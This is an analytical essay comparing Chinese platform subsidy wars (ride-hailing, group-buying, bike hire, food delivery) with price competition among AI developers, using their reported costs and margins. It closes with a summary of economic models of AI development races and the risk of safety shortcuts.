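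Didi and Kuaidi announced their merger on 14 February 2015. Kuaidi's chief executive told staff that the competition was unsustainable and that all investors in both companies wanted a merger. The companies kept both brands and both chief executives, so most of the early savings had to come from smaller discounts. Together they had 99.8% of the market for taxi apps. One of Didi's investors pointed out that this was still a small part of the 50 million taxi rides taken each day, and in 2015 most passengers could easily go back to hailing a taxi in the street.

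The merger didn't end the spending, because Uber had entered China a year earlier and the search company Baidu had just invested in Uber. Didi now recruited private drivers, as Uber did. Didi lost 12.2 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion) in 2015, according to company documents described in ChinaFile's *What's Next for Uber and Didi in China?*. Uber was losing about $1 billion a year in China. A data firm estimated that Didi had 72% of orders in 2015 and Uber 18%. By these figures, Didi handled four times as many orders as Uber but lost less than twice as much, which counts against McGee's argument that a dominant firm's losses grow in proportion to its size.

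Drivers received much of this money. A part-time Uber driver in Shanghai told Quartz (2016) that in April 2015 he earned 3,000 yuan a week in subsidies for three or four hours' driving a day. By the summer of 2016 he got 400 yuan for about the same hours.

Didi and Uber both had enough money to keep competing. *It Takes Two* (Zhou, 2016) reports that Didi announced $7.3 billion of new equity and debt in June 2016, enough to cover four years of losses at the 2015 rate. Uber had raised more than $6 billion and planned to spend most of it in China. But Uber had better uses for the money elsewhere, since it had yet to make a profit in any Chinese city, while its 30 best cities worldwide had earned it more than $1 billion.

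### The terms of the Uber deal

On 1 August 2016 Didi announced that it would buy Uber's Chinese business. The deal valued Didi at $28 billion and Uber China at $7 billion. Uber received 17.7% of the economic interest in the combined company, and Uber China's other shareholders received 2.3%. Didi also paid $1 billion for 1.47% of Uber itself.

Uber's stake in Didi was worth about $6.2 billion on paper. People close to Uber China told the Chinese magazine Caixin that Uber had invested $2.5 billion there, so the stake was worth more than twice what Uber had put in, even though it lost the war. Uber still held 12.8% of Didi in 2021, when its chief executive said he wanted to sell, according to BusinessLIVE's *Uber mulls selling Didi stake amid ‘little Chinese transparency’* (2021).

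Uber China's shareholders got 20% of the combined company, which was also Uber's share of the two companies' combined orders in 2015. If market share set the terms, each extra percentage point was worth about $350 million to those shareholders, so even a company that expected to lose had a reason to subsidise rides until the deal was signed. But the match may be a coincidence, because Uber's share was nearer 29% by the ride counts the companies gave in mid-2016.

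Four large investors, BlackRock, Hillhouse Capital, Tiger Global and China Life, held shares in both Uber and Didi. A fund that owned 2% of each would lose $4 million if Uber spent $100 million to attract Didi's passengers and Didi spent $100 million to win them back, and market shares would not change. Some of these investors reportedly urged the companies to stop subsidising rides and merge. The investors can't have ended the war by themselves, because merger rumours began in early 2015 and the fighting went on for another year and a half.

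The government published its ban on below-cost fares four days before the deal, and some analysts thought it drove the merger. But an Uber spokeswoman told Quartz that the company's average driver subsidy in China was already 80% lower in 2016 than in 2015. The ban probably mattered more for the future, because a company in second place could no longer plan to catch up with another round of subsidies. That made selling more attractive.

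### The merger review that never finished

The Ministry of Commerce, which reviewed mergers at the time, said on 2 August that neither company had notified it of the deal, which could not go ahead until they did. It added that Didi had not notified it of the Kuaidi merger either. Companies had to notify the ministry if their combined sales exceeded 2 billion yuan and each had sales of at least 400 million. Didi replied that neither company made a profit and that Uber China's revenue was too low to require notification.

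Profit was irrelevant because the test used sales, and whether Uber China met the threshold depended on how its revenue was counted. It was providing about 150 million trips a month by mid-2016. At half that number, with an average fare of 15 yuan and a commission of 20%, it would have taken in 2.7 billion yuan a year, far above the threshold. If Uber deducted its subsidies first, its revenue could have been close to zero. But deducting them would let a company avoid a merger review by spending more on subsidies. Wang Junlin, an antitrust lawyer, argued that subsidies should count towards revenue, according to Caixin Global's *One Year On, Didi-Uber Union Still Under Antitrust Scrutiny* (2017).

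China's Ministry of Commerce opened an investigation into Didi's merger with Uber China after a complaint from a third party. Fortune (2016) called this unexpected, because Didi's earlier merger with Kuaidi had drawn no such scrutiny. The maximum fine for failing to notify the ministry was 500,000 yuan, about $75,000, on a $35 billion deal. The ministry could also have blocked the merger, but the companies had already combined their operations, and some lawyers thought it more realistic to make Didi set up a new competitor.

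Sources told Yicai Global that the ministry was unlikely to take up the case formally. Didi used variable interest entities, companies that foreign investors control through contracts because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership. The ministry had not accepted a merger case involving such a company in many years.

SAMR took over merger reviews in 2018, and that November an official said it was still assessing Didi's deal with Uber (Lu, 2018). Uber said in its 2019 stock market filing that the regulator had never approved the deal, according to Bloomberg's *That's Awkward*. In July 2021, SAMR fined companies 500,000 yuan for each of 22 unreported deals, which involved eight Didi subsidiaries. Competition Policy International gives the example of a joint venture with the carmaker FAW. A later round of fines covered four more Didi cases.

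No public decision on the Uber deal seems to have followed, and the deal has not been undone. DiDi's accounts for 2025 still include 46.3 billion yuan of goodwill, the amount by which the price of the companies it bought exceeded the value of their assets. Much of that probably comes from Kuaidi and Uber China.

### Fares, drivers and new competitors

A week after the merger announcement, Beijing Youth Daily (2016) found that Didi and Uber had kept their list prices but cut their discounts. One passenger posted receipts showing that the same journey cost 2 yuan until 27 July, 5 yuan on 30 July and 2 August, and 7.60 yuan from 3 August. The first increase came before the merger was public, so the merger doesn't fully explain the higher fares.

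By September, thousands of people were complaining online. Cendrowski (2016), in *Didi's China Users Can't Stop Complaining About Higher Prices*, quotes a passenger whose usual $2.90 trip had risen to $5.40, and also describes longer waits and ruder drivers. These are anecdotes, and no study seems to have measured the merger's effect on fares, waiting times or drivers' pay.

In a survey that Tencent conducted for Didi, only half of drivers said they would keep driving without subsidies. Taxi drivers, however, expected to gain from the end of subsidies. One in Tianjin told Sixth Tone that his monthly income had fallen from about 5,500 yuan to less than 3,000 since the apps appeared.

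Didi argued that the merger could raise drivers' earnings by matching them with passengers more efficiently. *Mergers Between On-Demand Service Platforms*, a theoretical paper, explains how that could happen. Before a merger, a driver on one app may sit idle while a passenger on the other waits. Afterwards any driver can serve any passenger, so drivers get more work and passengers wait less, which attracts more of both. Fares rise in the model, but passengers and drivers can still end up better off. They are less likely to gain if many drivers already use both apps, as Chinese drivers were free to do, because those drivers can already serve both groups of passengers.

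The best measured evidence on platform mergers is *Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2022), which studied the merger of the two largest American pet-sitting platforms by comparing places where their market shares had differed beforehand. Customers of the surviving platform gained from having more sitters to choose from, but customers of the platform that closed did worse and tended to leave. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Some of Uber's Chinese customers may have had a similar experience to customers of the closed platform, but they probably lost less because rides vary less than pet sitters do.

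Competition returned to ride-hailing within about a year. The smaller company Yidao promised bigger rebates as soon as Didi announced the deal, according to Fortune (2016), but larger companies were a more serious challenge. Meituan began offering rides in several eastern cities, and in 2017 Alibaba's map app, AutoNavi, started listing other companies' cars.

*Platform of Platforms in Ride-Hailing* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024), a preliminary draft, describes how AutoNavi works. A passenger enters a destination, and AutoNavi sends it to every ride-hailing company on its list. Each company returns a fare and says whether it has a car nearby. The passenger ticks the acceptable offers, and AutoNavi assigns one of the available drivers. A small company pays about 600,000 yuan a year to join, and can therefore reach AutoNavi's passengers without spending heavily to attract its own.

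By June 2022 AutoNavi listed 221 companies, and 13 million people a day used it to request rides. The average city had 14 ride-hailing companies. *Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator* (2020) points out that competition normally splits drivers and passengers into smaller groups, which makes matching them harder. A shared app like AutoNavi can avoid much of that problem without a merger.

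The number of companies overstates the competition, because many are tiny, and of the 275 that Chen and colleagues counted, 94 each operated in only one city. Didi still had more than 90% of the market in late 2018, but passengers could switch easily, which limited how much it could charge.

Didi's adjusted profit on rides in China rose from 9.2 billion yuan in 2024 to 12.4 billion in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Didi's core business remains strong as global expansion pressures earnings*. One year's profit now roughly equals the company's 2015 loss. This could be recoupment after nine years, but lower costs and ten years of growth could have produced the same profit. Didi as a whole made an operating loss of 3.6 billion yuan in 2025, partly because it was expanding abroad.

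### The group-buying sites that ran out of money

Group-buying is the clearest Chinese case of attrition. China had more than 5,000 group-buying sites by 2011, most selling similar vouchers for the same restaurants and cinemas. A new site needed little more than a web page and some salespeople, so sites competed by cutting their commissions and by advertising.

Customers paid for vouchers in advance, and the sites paid merchants later. A growing site therefore always held cash it owed to others, much as ofo did with its deposits. When sales slowed, a site that had spent the cash on billboards needed money from new investors to pay merchants. In the second half of 2011, investors became much more cautious. Lashou, one of the largest sites, applied to list its shares in the United States that autumn and withdrew its application the following year.

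Meituan had raised $50 million that summer in a round led by Alibaba, and had spent much less than its rivals on outdoor advertising. Its founder, Wang Xing, showed reporters a company bank balance of about $62 million. A company with more cash than its rivals can gain by proving it, though Alibaba later hid its spending limit in food delivery.

Meituan also refunded customers for expired vouchers, which cost money but gave people a reason to return. Such decisions may not explain why it survived. With thousands of sites competing, a few were likely to survive whatever they did, and people study the winners' decisions much more closely than those of the sites that failed.

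In 2013 Meituan started delivering meals, which people buy far more often than cinema vouchers. Two years later it merged with Dianping, a restaurant review company backed by Tencent. The investment firm Sequoia held shares in both. Baidu kept competing through Nuomi, a rival site it had bought, but never caught up.

There is little evidence about what merchants earned afterwards. Chen's estimate that Meituan had a 36% operating margin on vouchers and hotels in 2024 suggests that winning this market was eventually very profitable, and merchants presumably provided much of the profit. Those margins also attracted Douyin, whose short videos proved a good way to sell restaurant vouchers.

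### The sale of Mobike

*Deal focus* (Liu, 2018) reported that Mobike and ofo held more than 90% of the bicycle hire market in early 2018 and that investors expected them to merge. The two companies never merged. Tencent had led Mobike's latest large funding round, and Alibaba backed ofo. The rivalry between Tencent and Alibaba made a merger harder but not impossible, since they had also backed Didi and Kuaidi, which did merge.

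In April 2018 Mobike's shareholders voted to sell the company to Meituan. Caixin Global's *Meituan Acquires Mobike in $2.7 Billion Deal* (2018) gives the price as $2.7 billion. Liu and Wu's *Meituan-Dianping Acquires Private Equity-Backed Mobike for US$3.7 Billion (Asia)* gives $3.7 billion because it includes $1 billion of debt that Meituan took on. China Daily reports that Meituan paid 65% in cash and the rest in its own shares, and that $320 million of the price was to go towards Mobike's future expenses.

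Some early investors in Mobike made excellent returns when Meituan bought it, although Mobike had not shown it could make a profit. Mobike was worth more to Meituan than on its own because riders who opened Meituan's app twice a day to unlock a bicycle could also order lunch there. Tencent owned shares in both companies, so it could support a sale that kept Mobike away from Alibaba.

Meituan, a richer company, took on Mobike's losses when it bought the business. Meituan's adjusted net loss in 2018 was 8.5 billion yuan, although food delivery, vouchers and hotels together made an operating profit. Mobike's customers did better than ofo's, because three months after the sale Mobike stopped requiring deposits and offered to return the ones it held.

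SHINE's *Meituan to fully acquire Mobike* reports that free rides were already disappearing before the sale because investors in both companies wanted smaller losses. In spring 2019, Mobike cut the riding time that one yuan bought in Beijing from 30 minutes to 15, so a half-hour ride cost 1.50 yuan. A competing service run by Didi made the same change within weeks. The two rivals may have been avoiding another subsidy war, or each may have needed the money to repair its bicycles.

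New companies quickly replaced ofo. Didi entered bicycle hire in 2018, and Hellobike grew to rival Mobike. Riders could still choose among three companies, all backed by wealthy investors, but none had much reason to give rides away again.

### The truce in food delivery

Food delivery has settled into a truce. Market shares hardly changed between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Wang reports that Meituan's selling expenses fell from more than 30 billion yuan a quarter to about 23 billion. Its rivals had been losing about 4 yuan more per order than Meituan, and by then the gap was less than 3 yuan.

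The truce may be fragile. The insider who said Meituan would tolerate a rival with up to 80% of its daily orders also gave order counts that put Alibaba at about 77%. If Meituan follows this rule, a modest promotion by Alibaba could restart the subsidies.

Prices rose as the coupons shrank, but no study seems to have measured restaurants' or couriers' incomes since then. The Fudan University team measured how the war harmed restaurants, and some of that harm should have reversed when the war ended. Restaurants that came to depend on delivery may still earn less than they did before February 2025, because they now pay commission on orders from customers who used to eat in.

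The companies also kept competing over groceries and other shop goods. By mid-2026, Alibaba was making half as many of these deliveries a day as Meituan. In February Meituan agreed to buy the grocery company Dingdong Maicai, which has more than 1,000 small neighbourhood warehouses, for $717 million. Warehouses are harder to abandon than coupons, so this contest may move more slowly and last longer.

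### What decided each ending

| Ending | Cash | Investors on both sides | The state | Better use for the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didi and Kuaidi merge, 2015 | Both had raised large sums | Investors on each side wanted a merger | No serious review | Competing with Uber |
| Didi buys Uber China, 2016 | Enough for several more years | At least four | New ban on below-cost fares; merger review never finished | Uber's profitable cities elsewhere |
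| Group-buying sites close, from 2011 | Most sites ran out | Sequoia, in Meituan and Dianping | Little involvement | Meal delivery, for Meituan |
| Meituan buys Mobike, 2018 | Mobike had heavy debts | Tencent, in buyer and seller | Many cities limited new bicycles | Meituan's other services |
| Food delivery truce, from late 2025 | JD.com was short, Alibaba was not | None with influence over all three | Summonses, an inquiry and draft rules | AI, for Alibaba |

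Cash reserves are a better guide to which companies lost than to when the wars ended. Lack of cash determined which group-buying sites failed and forced Mobike to find a buyer, but Didi and Uber stopped fighting while they still had billions. Alibaba could also have kept subsidizing meals, but it seems to have preferred to spend the money on AI.

Several of the deals involved companies with shared investors, but this doesn't guarantee that rivals will stop competing. DiDi's annual report says that some of its shareholders have also invested heavily in its competitors. An investor with a small stake on each side can introduce the two managements and argue for a merger, but can't force founders to accept one.

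The state may have had its largest effect by limiting how the wars could end. In 2016 Didi risked a fine of 500,000 yuan for merging with Uber's China business without permission. Since 2022 the Anti-Monopoly Law has allowed fines of up to 10% of a company's annual sales for an unapproved merger that harms competition. Meituan and Alibaba together had about 90% of restaurant deliveries by most estimates, so SAMR would almost certainly have blocked a merger between them, leaving them to cut their subsidies or keep fighting.

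## Are AI companies fighting a subsidy war?

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, now compete over AI models as well as shoppers, using some of the same methods. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices in a year when both reported operating losses. A price cut is a subsidy only if customers pay less than it costs to serve them. That is much easier to estimate for the American companies than for the Chinese ones.

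### Price cuts and giveaways in China

AI developers charge businesses by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In May 2024 ByteDance priced its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which it said was 99% below the industry average. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reports that Alibaba responded by cutting the prices of some models by up to 97%, and that hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses.

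Around Lunar New Year in February 2026, the companies turned to consumers. Alibaba budgeted 3 billion yuan to promote its Qwen chatbot, partly by paying for milk tea that people ordered through it. Tencent budgeted 1 billion yuan for cash gifts to users of its Yuanbao chatbot, and Baidu budgeted 500 million yuan for its campaign. Together, these budgets would have paid for about nine days of the food delivery war at its average rate. Alibaba's 3 billion yuan was only about 6% of what it spent on AI infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

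Another round of price cuts began in late May 2026, when DeepSeek lowered its prices and the phone maker Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99%. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that by mid-June Tencent had cut the price of one model by nearly 70%, MiniMax had halved the price of its new M3 models, and Alibaba was offering 50% off its newest model for a shopping festival. ByteDance launched a video model at half the price of the standard version. Later that month Alibaba cut prices on its coding platform, Qoder, during American working hours (Shen, 2026, *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*). DeepSeek's cheap V4-Flash kept up the pressure in August (Wang, 2026, *Alibaba unveils biggest Qwen model as DeepSeek deepens China's AI price war*). In November Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max at lower prices (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max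 with lower API prices and a million-token context window*).

Alibaba has also begun to charge for the Qwen app's office assistant, which used to be free. The top plan costs 128 yuan a month, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Introduces Paid Office Assistant Plans* (2026). 송 (2026), in *큐원 오피스 어시스턴트 연 200위안부터 유료화, 챗봇 자체는 무료 유지*, reports that the cheapest plan costs 200 yuan a year and the chatbot itself is still free, and points out that turning people who came for free bubble tea into subscribers is a separate problem. Alibaba has not given up on giveaways, since it was offering free memberships on 30 November.

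In 2025, MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, made a gross profit of about a quarter of its revenue and an adjusted loss of about three times its revenue. On average, it therefore charged customers more than it cost to serve them, and most of the loss came from other spending, mainly research. Outsiders can't easily make the same calculation for Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance, because their models are a small part of much larger businesses.

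### Cheaper tokens

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer could cut its price by 92% in a year and keep the same percentage margin. Much of the fall presumably comes from new, more efficient models that match older ones, so it explains a new model's low price better than a sudden price cut on an existing model. If Epoch AI calculated costs from the prices users pay, as such studies usually do, some of the fall could itself be subsidy.

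Falling costs can hardly explain Xiaomi's 99% cut. If the new price covers the cost, the old price was at least 100 times that cost. Perhaps few customers ever paid the old price, or the cut applied only to some tokens, such as text that customers send repeatedly and Xiaomi stores. If neither is true, Xiaomi is probably selling at a loss.

Alibaba's discount during American working hours may have been cheap to offer. Daytime in New York is night in Beijing, and a data centre costs almost as much to own when nobody is using it. If Alibaba served customers during those hours with machines that Chinese users leave idle overnight, any price above the cost of the electricity helped pay for the machines. A delivery platform can't do this with couriers, because it generally pays them for each delivery.

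### What a million tokens costs

The best public evidence on costs comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.28 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which gives the 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

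Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens a customer sends and $20 per million the model writes, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. A customer who sends four tokens for every one the model writes pays an average of $7.20 per million tokens. The table applies three cost estimates to that price. The OpenAI estimate uses early 2026 figures from 龙 (2026), *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*.

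| Estimate of cost | Share of revenue | Cost per million tokens | Margin per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cost of serving customers, first half of 2026 | 15% | $1.06 | $6.14 |
| All of Anthropic's computing, including research, third quarter of 2026 | 58% | $4.19 | $3.01 |
| OpenAI's cost of revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 61% | $4.42 | $2.78 |

Anthropic could halve the price to $3.60 and still charge more than three times the first estimate of what it costs to serve the customer, but that price would no longer cover a proportionate share of the computing it uses for research. A price war could therefore ruin a developer that makes a profit on every token, just as a drug company could fail by selling its pills for slightly more than they cost to make.

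These are averages across models and customers. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for publishing neither the number of tokens it processed nor its cost per token. It argues that American regulators should require both, as they require oil companies to report the barrels they produce and the cost per barrel. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. If they kept 20% of each sale and Anthropic counted that as a selling expense, its margin after paying them would be about 77%.

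Flat-rate subscriptions might hide a subsidy. Claude subscriptions cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, depending on the usage allowance, and provided 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At a cost of 15 cents per dollar of usage at list prices, Anthropic loses money on a $200 subscriber only if that person uses more than about $1,360 worth of tokens. A programmer who runs several AI agents all day might do so if the plan allowed it, but lighter users would cover much of the loss. Free chatbots are closer to the coupons of the platform wars. Sacra says more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week in August 2026. Most of them presumably paid nothing, though OpenAI has begun testing advertisements.

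### Where the losses come from

OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic, and almost all of the lost money goes on research. Zitron (2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron is a persistent critic of the AI industry, but the Financial Times verified the documents.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Billion dollars | Share of costs |
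|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | |
| Cost of revenue | 7.5 | 22% |
| Research and development | 19.2 | 56% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.7 | 17% |
| Administration | 1.6 | 5% |
| Operating loss | 20.9 | |

Excluding research spending, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion. It spent $3.35 on research for each dollar it spent on sales and marketing. Meituan spent 0.29 yuan on research for each yuan of marketing in the third quarter of 2026, when its subsidies were already much lower.

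*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss continued to grow, reaching $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $10 billion. The loss is more than 70 billion yuan, compared with the roughly 50 billion that the three delivery companies together lost on meals in their worst quarter. But OpenAI's revenue had risen almost 50% in three months, which Bloomberg attributed to new models, a push into AI agents and aggressive price cuts. Price cuts that attract enough business to pay for themselves would be ordinary competition. OpenAI's adjusted loss fell as a share of revenue from the previous quarter, which is consistent with the price cuts paying for themselves but doesn't show which of the three reasons mattered most.

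Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion, up 47%. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. By comparison, Meituan's extra marketing costs alone in the summer of 2025 were about as large as its usual quarterly profit from local business.

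Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

### Customers who can leave

| | Platform wars | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Moderate: more couriers, drivers or bicycles improve the service | Weak: a chatbot is little better for having other users |
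| Switching costs | Very low | Low, but higher for firms that have built software around one model |
| Multi-homing | Common | Common among businesses |
| Ecosystem value | Large for Alibaba | Large for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Google; small for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Depth of funding | Alibaba had about $80 billion in September 2025 | Anthropic had $146.6 billion in September 2026, including a credit line |
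| What the money buys | Mostly discounts, couriers and advertising | Mostly research and computing |

A restaurant needs diners to use the same delivery app, but a lawyer who uses Claude to check contracts gains almost nothing when another lawyer joins. AI developers may learn something from what their users do, and popular models attract more compatible software. These effects are weaker than those ride-hailing investors were counting on, and Didi still had competitors even with the stronger effects.

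Business customers can also switch quickly. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started offering its own legal product. Developers can use OpenRouter to choose among many companies' models, much as passengers use AutoNavi to choose among ride-hailing companies. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens processed and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, although ranking by tokens favours cheap models.

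Anthropic is trying to make it harder for customers to leave by offering lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending commitments. By the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than one quarter's revenue. Yet customers have mostly stayed so far. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

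### Which explanation fits?

Predation fits AI worst because American developers seem to charge businesses more than it costs to serve them. A developer that raised its prices after a rival left would also still face open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sacra notes that American hosting companies already sell access to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by some months, so only a developer at the frontier could charge much more, and only while its lead lasted.

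The ecosystem account explains China's giveaways well. Alibaba can sell cloud services and groceries to people who come for a free chatbot, and by offering them free milk tea it also teaches them to shop through the chatbot. Jiang quotes analysts at Bank of America who see little difference in ability among the leading Chinese models, which makes price and other services more important. Google can likewise put its Gemini models into its search engine and office software. It also gains when Anthropic, a competitor, does well, because it has invested in the company and will supply it with at least $121.3 billion of computing.

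OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses to fall back on, and a war of attrition best describes their competition. Each has to keep paying for research to stay near the frontier, and each would probably earn more if the other dropped out. Their contest differs from the platform wars because they compete mainly through research spending, and a firm that quits keeps its models and some of what it learned. In the standard model of a war of attrition, that money is wasted.

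Long computing contracts could make such a war longer. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases by November 2026, and OpenAI to an estimated $665 billion by the end of 2025. In the earlier example, two equal firms fight over a market worth 100 billion yuan, and each spends 10 billion a quarter. If each has already signed contracts for half of that spending, quitting saves it only 5 billion a quarter, so the war lasts twice as long on average, as it would if a regulator halved the spending. But here the firms keep spending at the full rate, so together they spend 200 billion, twice what the market is worth. A firm that could rent out its unused computers would recover part of the money and have more reason to quit.

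Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to running out of money. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, about as much as it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It had $146.6 billion available, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in March 2026 and expected to use up $25 billion that year and $57 billion in 2027. On that forecast, its money would last until late 2027 without new funding.

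### The case that AI is different in kind

In food delivery, the winner could expect at most a little more than the usual profit of one yuan an order, and winning more orders didn't help a platform improve the food. AI developers, by contrast, hope that their models will do much of the research that produces the next ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In November Anthropic added a warning that it might soon reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

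If better models speed up research, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. The prize would then be far larger than today's market, and a firm would have good reason to accept losses that no delivery company could justify. In a war of attrition, both firms become steadily less likely to quit if the prize grows faster than the cost of fighting. OpenAI's revenue, a rough guide to the size of the prize, grew three and a half times in 2025, while its research spending grew two and a half times.

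Demand for AI is also growing for reasons other than discounts. Anthropic's revenue rose more than 1,000% in a year while it charged several times what it cost to serve customers. By contrast, Chinese consumers ordered more lunches in 2025 largely because subsidies covered part of the price.

The evidence for a lead that keeps growing is much weaker. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but in the third its growth slowed sharply while OpenAI's recovered. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less impressive relative to the competition. OpenAI's earlier lead didn't last either, and in China several companies now offer models of similar quality. Leads could last longer if AI takes over much more of the research, since they may have been short partly because people were still doing most of it.

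Developers may also spend heavily in pursuit of a runaway lead that none of them achieves. Investors in Chinese bike-sharing expected one company to take the whole market and paid for millions of bicycles, but three operators ended up sharing it. An AI developer that makes the same mistake will still have a model to sell.

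## Safety under competition at AI developers

A developer that expects one company to gain a runaway lead has a strong reason to hurry. Anthropic's customers pay several times what it costs to serve them, so thin margins are unlikely to push it into shortcuts on safety. But safety testing also takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead.

### A race that rewards recklessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation, and recent work on AI competition still builds on the model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where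 s is the winner's own level of safety, whatever precautions the other teams took.

In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill a team can have, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ = 1, the least skilled team can match the most skilled by dropping every precaution while the most skilled team takes them all.

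Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (e = 1), μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose s = 0.5, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety to 0.49 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.5, so it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, so it loses 0.005. Neither team therefore gains by changing its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. If both teams agreed on complete safety, the expected value of the race to each would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

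The result changes if the teams know more about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows all the capabilities, the size of the strongest team's lead limits how careful it is. For example, with e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, that team chooses s = 0.3. The table applies the formulas to races with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all |
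|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity between them and more knowledge of one another's capabilities make a disaster more likely. The exception is that extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. With μ (the importance of skill relative to recklessness) at 6 and e (enmity) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

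Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Didi's merger with Uber's Chinese business is a discouraging precedent, since Didi's checks on drivers were still poor two years later. Their model also assumes that the race has a single finishing line and that only one team wins a prize, whereas no AI developer has kept a lead for long. It treats precautions purely as a drawback, although customers may prefer an AI model that behaves predictably. If they do, developers are less tempted to skimp on precautions than the table suggests.

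### Why fear of disaster may not slow a race

In ordinary investment theory, a firm facing a large and uncertain loss benefits from waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why this may not hold for very powerful AI. A firm can normally avoid a loss by not investing, but an AI catastrophe would hit developers that had waited as hard as the one that caused it. If a developer expects its rival to go ahead regardless, it faces the risk of catastrophe either way, and its decision changes only who gets the prize.

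This argument holds only if a developer's decision to wait makes no difference to the danger. Waiting does reduce the risk if the rival is more careful, or if the rival would then feel safe enough to slow down too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to top speed, while safety research also advances. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the hazard is low, both firms race and can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold development to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes a slowdown easier, but a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

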